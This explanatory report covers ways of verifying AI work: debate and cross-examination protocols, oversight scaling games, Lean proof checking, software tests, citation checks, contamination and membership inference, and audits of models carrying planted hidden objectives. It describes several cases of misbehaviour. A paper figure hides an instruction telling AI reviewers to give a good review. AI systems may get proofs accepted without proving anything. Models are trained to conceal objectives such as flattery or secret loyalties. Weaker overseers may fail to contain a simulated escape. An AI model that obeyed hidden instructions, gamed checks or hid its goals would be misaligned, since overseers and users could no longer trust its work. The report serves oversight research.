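Prover-estimator debate therefore deals with obfuscation partly by rejecting some true claims. Its theorem is about average rewards, which are meant to train debaters to answer correctly, and it doesn't guarantee that the winner of any particular debate is right. The estimator's work grows very quickly with the number of smaller claims in each round, so that number has to stay low. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the error. The paper leaves open what happens if human judges are consistently wrong about something.

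### Questions that a false claim is unlikely to survive

A person can cross-examine an AI system without using a second one. In the method that Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, a person questions the model that gave the answer, and only checks that the person carries out count as evidence. The claim stays fixed throughout. In each round, the person chooses a question, the model supplies the details, and the person checks them. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if one fails or the rounds run out first.

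The number of checks needed depends on two figures for each round. One is q, the highest chance that a false claim passes if the person carries out the check properly. The other is c, the lowest chance that the person does so. In the worst case, a false claim always passes a check that the person gets wrong, so:

chance that a false claim passes ≤ 1 − c · (1 − q)

If q is 0.4 and the person never makes a mistake, a false claim has at most a 0.4^5, or about 1%, chance of surviving five checks. If the person carries out each check properly only 90% of the time, that limit rises to 46% for one check and about 2% for five. A true claim is then guaranteed only a 59% chance of passing all five, even if the model always answers well.

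Both limits have to hold at every point in the conversation, whatever the model has said so far, and not just on average. Suppose 60% of people always catch a certain false claim and 40% never do. The claim survives a check 40% of the time on average. If the checks were independent, it would survive five in a row about 1% of the time, but it still gets past 40% of people. Similarly, within one conversation, a model that survives the first check can steer the person towards questions it can answer truthfully, so passing four more checks proves very little.

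One solution is to mix follow-up questions with random checks. Before the conversation starts, the conference organiser described earlier could list every requirement and fix the probability that a round will be used to check one drawn at random. In the other rounds, the organiser can pursue anything that looks suspicious. The guarantee comes entirely from the random draws, so the model's answers can't weaken it.

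Random checks can take far too long, however. Zhang and colleagues consider a schedule with 100 requirements and perhaps only one clash, and an organiser who checks correctly 90% of the time. They calculate that keeping the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5% takes more than 300 passed checks. Freivalds' check for matrix multiplication needs far fewer rounds, because each round is much more likely to expose an error. In one example with assumed figures for human reliability, the chance of accepting a wrong product was at most 3.3% after five rounds. It was at most 6.2% when the multiplication was redone by hand, because a single long calculation leaves more room for mistakes.

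Nobody has yet tested the method on people, but the researchers ran a looser version in which one AI model questioned another without fixed checks or a threshold. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right first answers and 15% of its wrong ones, counting only answers that Sonnet never changed. On 513 questions from a harder set, Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones. Haiku's approval therefore helped identify right answers only on the first set, possibly because it lacked the knowledge to challenge the claims that mattered on the second.

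### What a debate has to beat

Carro and colleagues summarise the early experiments on debate, which gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than advice from a single expert when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger AI models helped weaker judges in the same kind of task, especially when the debaters had become more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak AI models as judges on a wide range of tasks. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

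Debate may succeed with hidden texts partly because the debaters quote passages that the judge would otherwise never have seen. Quoting them is useful, but it is closer to searching than to exposing a bad argument. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too.

The results depend on what debate is compared with as much as on the task. Most of these studies compared it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that researchers assign, and the assigned answer is wrong half the time. A judge who always agrees with the adviser is therefore right half the time. Khan and colleagues found that better advisers can make judges less accurate, because they also argue more convincingly for wrong answers.

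A chatbot normally gives users the answer it has worked out itself. This resembles open consultancy, in which the model chooses an answer and defends it, and the person decides whether to accept it. If the model is right 90% of the time, someone who always believes it is also right 90% of the time. A debate that brings judges to 80% accuracy would be 30 points better than always believing an adviser who is wrong half the time, but 10 points worse than always believing this chatbot.

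The experiment by Carro and colleagues shows how large this difference can be. They recruited 507 people for five versions of the experiment and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported exploratory research. About half of participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Among those who read a debate, the share choosing the right statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Others questioned a single adviser, which had to defend the right statement in some sessions and the wrong one in others. Among them, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

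The improvement in the debate group was statistically significant. The comparison between the groups is weaker evidence, because the debate group started ten points lower and, judging from the percentages, the groups had only about 90 and 80 people. A nine-point difference in final accuracy between groups of that size could be due to chance. Combining several people's judgments by vote, with more weight for confident people, gave the best result, 65.3%. Discussing the debate in a group did not help.

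The researchers also asked AI models these questions, and the models picked the right statement much more often than people did. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93%, before reading any debate and without instructions to hold a particular belief. A person who had asked one of these models would probably have done much better than the people who read a debate between two copies of a stronger model.

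Supporters of debate can reply that the procedure is meant for systems that may be trying to deceive their users. High average accuracy on ordinary questions is not very reassuring from such a system. An adviser who is wrong half the time is a reasonable test of whether people can resist a false argument, and also gives researchers enough wrong answers to study. But someone deciding whether to use debate today needs to know whether it improves on the answer the model would have given without it.

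Recchia and colleagues, whose participants couldn't improve on the model's own answers, describe open consultancy as "difficult to beat reliably". They credit the idea to Roger (2024), who wanted an even harder comparison, with an adviser also trained to be as persuasive as possible. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate beat consultancy on disputed claims, including some about COVID-19, with human judges right 70.1% of the time. But there still seems to be no published experiment in which people did better with debate than with open consultancy from a leading model.

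### Debate before an AI judge

Such a test now exists for AI judges. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve a problem and defend its solution before a weaker judge. In the debate version, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic. It could agree or disagree with the solution, so neither copy had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 grid puzzles, all with ground truth.

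They scored the judges with a version of F1 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The table shows how much the critic raised that score compared with open consultancy.

| Model that answers and criticises | Judge | Task | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 |
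| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. In the three pairs where debate helped, it lowered the false-pass rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the false-alarm rate about the same. The critic could give the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program failed.

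In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had the critic's objection, which it mostly just summarised. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an organisation could measure the critic's advantage and the judge's checking before relying on a critic.

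Judges did about as well when the researchers removed the rebuttals from the debate and kept only the critic's first statement. One independent critique may therefore be enough to check a single answer of this kind, and it takes less computation. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which the study didn't test.

AI judges did less well on the questions that Carro and colleagues used. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance, and that of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. A copy of Opus 4.5 argued for the false statement in every debate, and the judges could not run a test to see who was right. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests that judging persuasive arguments is too hard for weak judges. It proposes that the two systems instead work together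 to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can verify.

### When the gap in ability grows

All of these methods rely on the judge being able to settle the point on which the dispute depends, which may become harder as the gap in ability between AI systems and their judges grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues at MIT tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it, then estimated how often the overseer would succeed against a more capable opponent.

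They measured general ability with Elo scores, a rating system from chess, taken from a website where people compare chatbots. A gap of 400 points means people would prefer the stronger model's reply about ten times out of eleven. At that gap, the estimated success rate was 9.4% for containing an AI system in a simulated escape, 10.0% for spotting a hidden weakness in code and 13.5% for finding the culprit in the party game Mafia. For debate it was 51.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing. These estimates already allow for several steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Success generally fell further as the gap widened.

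In debate, greater capability helped judges find the truth but didn't help debaters mislead them. With hidden weaknesses in code, greater capability helped the attacker more. Better attackers wrote working changes more often, but didn't hide them any more cleverly.

The researchers acknowledge that the games are simple and that they told the models to deceive instead of training them to. They also assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other, whereas advanced systems might cooperate to fool the judge. The figures for a 400-point gap probably involve some extrapolation, because the researchers' own post about an earlier version, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, lists 14 models whose scores lie within 274 points of one another. One reader of the post asked whether debate is limited by how well the judging model can resist deception.

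## Proof checkers, software tests and retrieved sources

A good argument for a wrong answer can persuade a person or an AI judge, but not a program that checks a proof line by line, because the program only applies fixed rules. In their survey of automated research systems, Ding and colleagues argue that AI discoveries are trustworthy when a check like this, rather than the model's own judgment, determines which results are accepted. One of their examples is FunSearch, which has produced new mathematical results by having a language model write programs that an ordinary computer runs and scores. By contrast, ChemCrow's developers reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work in their chemistry system.

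These checks can be very reliable, but only for what they test, which is often narrower than what the person wants to know.

### How a proof checker works

Lean, introduced in 2013, is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. To prove in Lean that the square of an odd number is odd, someone first defines an odd number as one that equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k, then states the claim and supplies a proof. The proof is that if n = 2k + 1, then n² = 4k² + 4k + 1, which equals 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, so n² fits the definition too. Lean checks that the expressions are equal and that the result has the required form. If the brackets contained 2k² + k instead, Lean would reject the proof.

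People rarely write out every step of a proof themselves. They use tactics, small programs that look for the steps, and increasingly they use AI. Either can make mistakes, but whatever they produce goes to Lean's kernel, a small program that checks each step against the rules of logic. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes this design as untrusted proof search over a tiny trusted base. A reader has to trust the kernel, but not the tactics, the AI or the person who used them.

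This is why it no longer matters who wrote the proof. No mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on, so they normally take an author's reputation into account. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this inability to check everything a "trust bottleneck". With Lean, people who have never met can build on each other's proofs.

A proof can be convincing even when hardly anyone understands it. OpenAI's models found solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, that "blow up", or grow without limit, in a finite time. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call the written proof mostly incomprehensible but have little doubt that it is correct, because it came with a Lean version.

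### Reading the statement

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't tell whether the statement means what the reader thinks it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In ordinary notation, the Lean version in the post is:

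for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as properly written, though it would reject any proof of it.

People would discover that mistake when they tried to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone tries to exclude zero by adding the condition a · b · c > 0, but types < instead of >. A product of natural numbers is never below zero, so no numbers meet the condition, and any claim about such numbers is automatically true. Lean would accept a very short proof, even if someone named the result "Fermat's Last Theorem".

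Someone therefore has to read the statement and every definition it uses. A mathematician who knows Lean could do this quickly for Fermat's theorem, but other statements take much longer. Experts have carefully checked the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library, but it lacks many that advanced mathematics needs. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A non-expert who can't read that code may have good reason to trust that a proof is valid, but still not know what it proves.

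### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an unreleased model. The company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), it withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement.

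None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, which isn't surprising, since Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. According to the web page *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI had warned that some of the results without Lean versions "could have issues".

A manuscript can also come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main result. The release included code for 290 theorems, but in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything. Avigad and colleagues add that many of the written papers differ from their formal versions in subtle or significant ways.

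A reader who hears that a result "is checked in Lean" therefore needs to ask which statement Lean checked. In mid-November, the Xena post said that nobody had yet done all the necessary tests on many of OpenAI's papers, although there was no particular reason to expect the papers to fail.

### Errors in a human proof

Proof checkers also find mistakes that human experts have missed. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to write a Lean version of the proof, about 43.1 million lines long, in 24 days.

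The work exposed problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typing errors, errors in tables and missing conditions, but the Lean version had to depart from the published record in a noteworthy way at 34 points. The most serious problem concerned a key step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it differently in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

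The formal statement of the classification is itself hard to check. The file that contains it draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 hold the definitions that matter. These include the definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, which fit none of the infinite families. The Xena post says that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and it calls the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

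The proof is good evidence against some mistakes in the definitions. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, and nobody could prove the list complete. But a definition could be too loose and let extra groups onto the list. That would make the theorem easier to prove, so a successful proof doesn't rule out that mistake.

### Can a proof fool the checker?

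*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain accidental mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to trick the user or the system. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. Even without bad intentions, an AI system whose training rewards it for getting proofs accepted may find a way to get them accepted without proving anything.

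Lean accepts axioms without proof, so anyone can "prove" a theorem by declaring it an axiom. Users can also type "sorry" in place of a missing proof and carry on. The manual sets out four increasingly strict checks to catch such problems.

| Check | What it can catch | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Look for Lean's tick marks beside the theorem | A gap in the proof of that theorem | The files it builds on |
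| List every axiom the proof uses | Gaps in earlier results, and invented axioms | That no code has bypassed the kernel |
| Run the stored proof through the kernel again | Theorems added without a check | That nobody has attacked the computer or changed what the statement means |
| Write the statement separately, build the proof in isolation and compare | A proof of a different statement, and attacks on the computer | The statement, the isolation, the comparison program and the kernel |

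Such checks can require a powerful computer. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked the Xena post's author to examine its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's own machine soon ran out of memory. Anthropic then provided temporary access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which could run the code.

The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it even though it was invalid. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the developers' account that they released a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that a malicious program could have used the bug to prove any theorem, even under the strictest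 of the four checks.

A second, separately written checker called nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. A second checker therefore protects less against someone looking for weaknesses in both checkers than against accidental errors. Lean's developers now plan to support more checkers, and *Lean 4.34.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) lists fixes for three more kernel bugs, which AI systems helped to find.

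These bugs are not a strong reason to doubt ordinary Lean proofs. A proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger one, and for most results a misleading theorem statement is probably a bigger risk than a faulty kernel.

### What software tests cover

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. The comparison is as mechanical as a proof check, but testing covers only the inputs that somebody chose. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers, a common size in computing, has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take nearly 600 years.

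Tests can still give evidence about untried inputs if the tested inputs are a random sample of real use. A program that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 such tests in a row only about 5% of the time, so 300 passes are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This may be enough for a recipe converter, but it is much weaker evidence of security, because an attacker will search for the rare inputs that fail.

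A formal proof can cover every input. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a file-compression library, into Lean. The new version passed the tests, and the AI system then proved it correct for every input. As in mathematics, somebody has to read the definition of "correct" used in the proof. One natural requirement is that decompressing a file gives back the original, but a program that left every file unchanged would meet it without compressing anything.

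Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, note that developers rarely write tests before asking an AI system for code, so the system often writes both the code and the tests. Such tests are not independent evidence that the code is correct, and the user has to check whether they reflect the original request.

Suppose a shop owner asks for 10% off orders over $100, and the AI system misreads this as including orders of exactly $100. Its program charges $90 for such an order, and its test passes because the test contains the same misreading. The owner would probably notice the mistake in a plain sentence such as "an order of exactly $100 costs $90", but may be unable to find it in code.

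For this reason, Wang and colleagues want AI systems to give users evidence they can interpret, such as visual previews and interactive summaries. They cite a survey in which less experienced developers reported the largest productivity gains from AI and also the most difficulty reviewing its code. People who can't program presumably find reviewing it even harder, since they can't write a test or tell whether an existing one is good.

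### Copying a program and designing a new one

Testing is much easier when an older program already supplies the right answers. Porting a program means rewriting it, for instance in another programming language, without changing its behaviour. A computer can run the old and new versions on the same millions of inputs and compare the results. Every difference gives the AI system a specific case to fix.

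But the comparison counts the old program's mistakes as correct, so a faithful copy will repeat them. It can also miss differences on untested inputs or in properties other than the output, such as speed and security.

A new program has no older version to supply the answers. A tennis club replacing its online booking system can look at what the old one does, but if the system is the club's first, someone must decide what happens when two members book the same court at the same moment, or when rain cancels a booking that a member has paid for.

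Automatic checks can still help with a new program. A computer can test whether any court is booked twice for the same hour without needing a correct timetable for comparison. But somebody has to think of that requirement first. Wang and colleagues describe how AI systems often start writing code before working out what the user left unsaid, so users repeatedly have to reject the result and explain what they want. The club's secretary may discover a requirement only when a member complains, and no automatic test can show whether members will find the system pleasant to use.

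### Checking a source

Many AI systems now search the web and cite what they find. The easiest thing to check about a citation is whether the source exists, yet people still miss invented sources. Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed, a database of medical research. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that about one in 277 papers published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that does not exist, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, around the time AI writing tools became common, though the timing alone doesn't prove that AI invented the references. For court filings, Lee's register gives a count of cases but no comparable rate.

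A program can look up every reference in a database, but it needs some way to tell an invented paper from a badly formatted reference to a real one. Topaz's group used AI for this. A person checking references has to look for the exact article, because invented references often contain real names and a quick search for the author can mislead. The editors of an education journal published an editorial, since retracted by the publisher, with 31 references. At least nine pointed to nonexistent articles or gave the wrong journal or author names. Some credited real scholars with articles they had not written.

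As with court cases, a real source may not support the claim. A chatbot might cite a trial as evidence that a drug prevents strokes, when the trial included only people who had already had one. To notice this, the reader has to open the paper, find out who took part and realise why it matters.

An AI judge can read the source instead, but the source may contain text written to influence it. Nick Brown, who looks for problems in scientific papers, found a figure containing a hidden instruction to give the paper a good review. The lettering was tiny and matched the colour of the graph, so a human reader would probably miss it, but an AI reviewer might follow it.

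A source can also exist and support the claim but still be wrong. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* describes a 2025 study that other publications cited hundreds of times before its publisher retracted it over concerns about its reliability. If a chatbot had cited the study as evidence that ChatGPT helps students learn, the citation would have passed both earlier checks.

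Anyone can look up whether a journal has retracted a paper, but AI systems don't always do so. In a test reported in the AI Incident Database, Weikuan Gu and colleagues asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers cited retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. The test used GPT-4o, now an old model.

Retraction notices also cover only problems that somebody has already found. A psychology journal published a survey of 1,923 adults about using generative AI at work, and *Time* covered the results. Sandra Grinschgl, a researcher in the field, then noticed that the bars in one chart did not match their labels. The journal eventually retracted the paper after its author refused to share the data. Until then, a non-expert could have found the paper, confirmed that it supported a chatbot's claim and seen no warning.

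### Checkable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They are mainly concerned with whether AI can automate AI research. They point out that most tests of this use tasks where success is easy to verify, and that AI systems have improved rapidly on those tasks. When the researchers tested leading AI agents on open-ended research instead, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

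There is good reason to expect such a gap. With a reliable automatic check, an AI system can make thousands of attempts and keep only those that pass, and its developers can train it on the results without paying people to mark them. On open-ended tasks, feedback has to come from people or AI judges, and training on their approval may make answers more convincing without making them more correct.

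However, one round of tests doesn't show that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve, which should give better evidence. The boundary between the two kinds of task also moves. Until recently, experts needed years to read and check a proof as long as the classification of finite simple groups, and de Moura says people had not expected an AI system to be able to prove the zlib code correct yet.

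AI systems have also done work that experts value for more than its correctness. Avigad and colleagues praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, and Anthropic's on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. They write that both contributed to understanding and that other mathematicians have built on them. This is evidence against the idea that AI does well only where a program can mark the answer, though two successes are weak evidence of how often it happens.

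The same mathematicians also describe correct work that was of little use. In February 2026, the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results about packing spheres in higher dimensions, which a group of mathematicians was already working on. The group found that cleaning up the AI-generated code wasn't worth the effort, so they discarded it and wrote their own, still with a lot of help from AI. Lean can check that such code is correct, but not whether people can learn from it or build on it.

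Often, one part of a task is easy to check and another is not. A-Lab, an automated laboratory, made dozens of inorganic compounds, but Ding and colleagues note that later critics questioned how it had identified them. The answers non-experts ask for often have the same mix. A parent can use a calculator to check a chatbot's arithmetic for a child's dose of medicine, but not to check whether the child needs that medicine.

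## What cannot be checked without the training data

Suppose the parent learns that the chatbot scored 90% on a test of children's medicine. How much this should reassure the parent depends on the chatbot's training data. If the data contained the test questions and their answers, the score partly measures memory. If the child has a rare kidney condition and the data contained hardly any such cases, the score may be a poor guide to this answer, even if the chatbot had never seen the test questions.

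The training data also matters to a student who wants to know whether a chatbot copied a paragraph. A web search may find the original, but finding nothing doesn't prove that the paragraph is new, because it may come from a book or a deleted page. A company may worry that somebody has planted a behaviour in a model, such as favouring one supplier, that appears only in certain circumstances. Testing the model's outputs could reveal the behaviour only if the tests happened to include those circumstances.

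Other questions don't depend on the training data. For example, an auditor can measure how differently a system treats two groups by comparing its outputs for each. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) and estimated this difference for each one. Sending more queries and using a larger program to analyse the answers improved the estimates more than seeing the classifiers' internals did.

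### How contamination inflates a score

Suppose the medical test has 1,000 questions and the chatbot scores 90%, so it gets 100 wrong. If 300 of the questions were in its training data with their answers, and it got all 300 right, then all 100 wrong answers were among the other 700 questions. It got 600 of those 700 right, or about 86%.

More generally, let S be the reported score, c the share of questions in the training data and m the accuracy on those questions. The accuracy on the rest is then:

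(S − c · m) / (1 − c)

The table applies this to a score of 90%, assuming that the system gets every contaminated question right.

| Share of questions in the training data | Accuracy on the rest | Gap from the reported 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0 points |
| 10% | 89% | 1 point |
| 30% | 86% | 4 points |
| 50% | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 67% | 23 points |
| 80% | 50% | 40 points |
| 90% | 0% | 90 points |

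The gap keeps growing faster because the same 100 errors fall on fewer and fewer unseen questions. Even the four-point gap could mislead someone choosing between two systems, because a rival that scored 88% without contamination would rank lower on the test but do better on new questions.

A model doesn't always memorize what it trained on. If the chatbot got only 95% of the contaminated questions right, its accuracy on the rest would be about 88%. The contaminated questions may also be easier than the others, perhaps because they are old and widely discussed, in which case the gap in accuracy would overstate the effect of memorization. Someone with the training data can search it for the test questions and score the two groups separately, but an outsider knows only the overall score of 90%, which is consistent with every row of the table.

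### New questions and reworded ones

An outsider can write new questions instead. If the chatbot scores 90% on the public test and 86% on new questions, contamination could explain the difference, but so could harder questions or bad luck. With 200 new questions, the 86% score has a margin of error of almost five points either way. The outsider would need about 1,000 to be fairly sure that a four-point gap was not luck, and would still have to show that the new questions were no harder than the old ones.

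New questions can also end up in the next model's training data once somebody publishes them. Keeping them private delays this, but an auditor usually has to send them to the model maker's computers to run the test, and the public can't read the questions, so it has to trust the auditor.

Altering existing questions takes less work. If an auditor changes the numbers in a maths problem, a memorised answer becomes wrong, so a sharp drop in accuracy suggests memorisation, though some of the drop may come from harder sums. Rewording works badly for factual questions. "Which vitamin prevents scurvy?" has the same answer however the auditor phrases it, so a system that had memorised the answer would probably pass both versions. The training data may also contain reworded copies of the test.

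Many users want to know only how the system will do on questions it hasn't seen. A good score on new questions is enough for them, even if the old test was contaminated. But new questions can't establish how the maker got its published score, and they are scarce for rare cases. A hospital that has treated three children with a condition can write only three questions from its own records, and three correct answers would be weak evidence of how the system would do on a fourth child's case.

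### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It works because models tend to predict text they were trained on better than other text. The simplest version measures the model's prediction error on the text and classifies the text as training data if the error is below a chosen threshold. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that this method wrongly identifies many texts as training data because some texts are easy for any model to predict, even one that wasn't trained on them. A standard clause in a rental contract is probably an example.

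A stronger version, the Likelihood Ratio Attack or LiRA, allows for how predictable the text is anyway. The tester trains many reference models like the one under test, some on data that includes the text and some on data that doesn't. This shows how much surprise to expect in each case. The tester then measures the surprise of the real model and calculates:

P(this much surprise | text in the data) / P(this much surprise | text not in the data)

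A high ratio is evidence that the model trained on the text.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried this on a much larger scale than earlier work, training more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion weights. They measured how often a random text from the training data scored higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing would give 50%. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the result ranged from 54.7% to 69.9% depending on the model's size, and was 55.3% for the largest model.

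The test worked better when a model had seen the same text more than once. Training one small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the figure from 62.0% to 74.4%. A test question that many websites have copied may therefore be easier to detect than one that appeared on a single page.

Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models in most of their tests, but nobody outside the company that makes a leading commercial model could afford to train 128 copies of it. Outsiders have to use weaker tests without reference models, and these often barely beat guessing in controlled comparisons. Some earlier studies had reported figures of about 80%, but they compared texts from before a model's training cut-off date with texts from after it. A test can tell those apart by their age, without any knowledge of what the model trained on. For example, an article about an event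 in 2023 cannot have been in data collected in 2017.

The reliability of a positive result also depends on how many of the tested texts were in the training data. Suppose a test flags 10% of the texts that were in the data and 1% of those that weren't. If half of 10,000 texts were in the data, the test flags 500 of them and 50 others, so a flag is right 91% of the time. If only 100 were in the data, it flags 10 of them and 99 others, so a flag is right 9% of the time. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's flags went from almost always right to much less reliable once the researchers used realistic proportions and models that had not memorised their data too closely. The texts LiRA flagged most confidently also changed from run to run, although its overall ranking of texts remained informative.

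An author who wants to prove in court that a company trained a model on a book needs to know the test's false-positive rate, which is the chance that it would give a positive result if the company had not used the book. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that no outsider can work out this rate for a commercial model. Measuring it would require training the same model again without the book, which takes the company's data, its methods and a great deal of money.

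Comparing the book with similar texts that the company can't have used, such as the author's unpublished drafts, doesn't solve this. Other people quote and review a published book, so a model trained on those quotes and reviews could predict the final version better than the drafts, even if it never trained on the book itself. The same could happen with test questions that people discuss online.

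In one of the sounder methods that Zhang, Das and colleagues describe, a news site adds a random nine-digit number to an article before publishing it. Later, the site ranks all billion possible numbers by how predictable they are to the model. If the model never trained on the article, the real number has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ranking among the 1,000 most predictable. The site knows this false-positive rate because it chose the number at random. The method doesn't work for articles that are already online without such a number.

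If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, that is also strong evidence that the passage was in its training data, since this would hardly ever happen by coincidence. Failure to reproduce a passage is much weaker evidence that it was absent. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between whether they could extract a text from a model and whether membership inference detected it.

### The auditing game

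Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, studied what outsiders need to find an objective planted in a model. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users wouldn't want it, and to keep this secret. Four teams then looked for the objective without knowing what it was or how the researchers had trained the model.

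Three of the teams could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it, a result Goyal and colleagues also report. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, writing prompts meant to expose the objective, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts.

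One failed team is weak evidence, because its members may have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams also had both the data and the weights, so the game doesn't show how much each one helped. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a follow-up that helps a little with both problems, because an AI investigator can play the same game many times from the same starting point. It found the objective in 13% of runs, and 42% of the time when the researchers pooled the findings of many investigators. Searching the training data and using interpretability tools, which examine the model's internals, were both key to winning. The researchers developed the investigator on this same game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

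### Can a second AI replace the missing data?

In that follow-up, the second AI system could search the training data. Without the data, it has to work from the first model's behaviour, as a person would, though it can try far more prompts. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to admit it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

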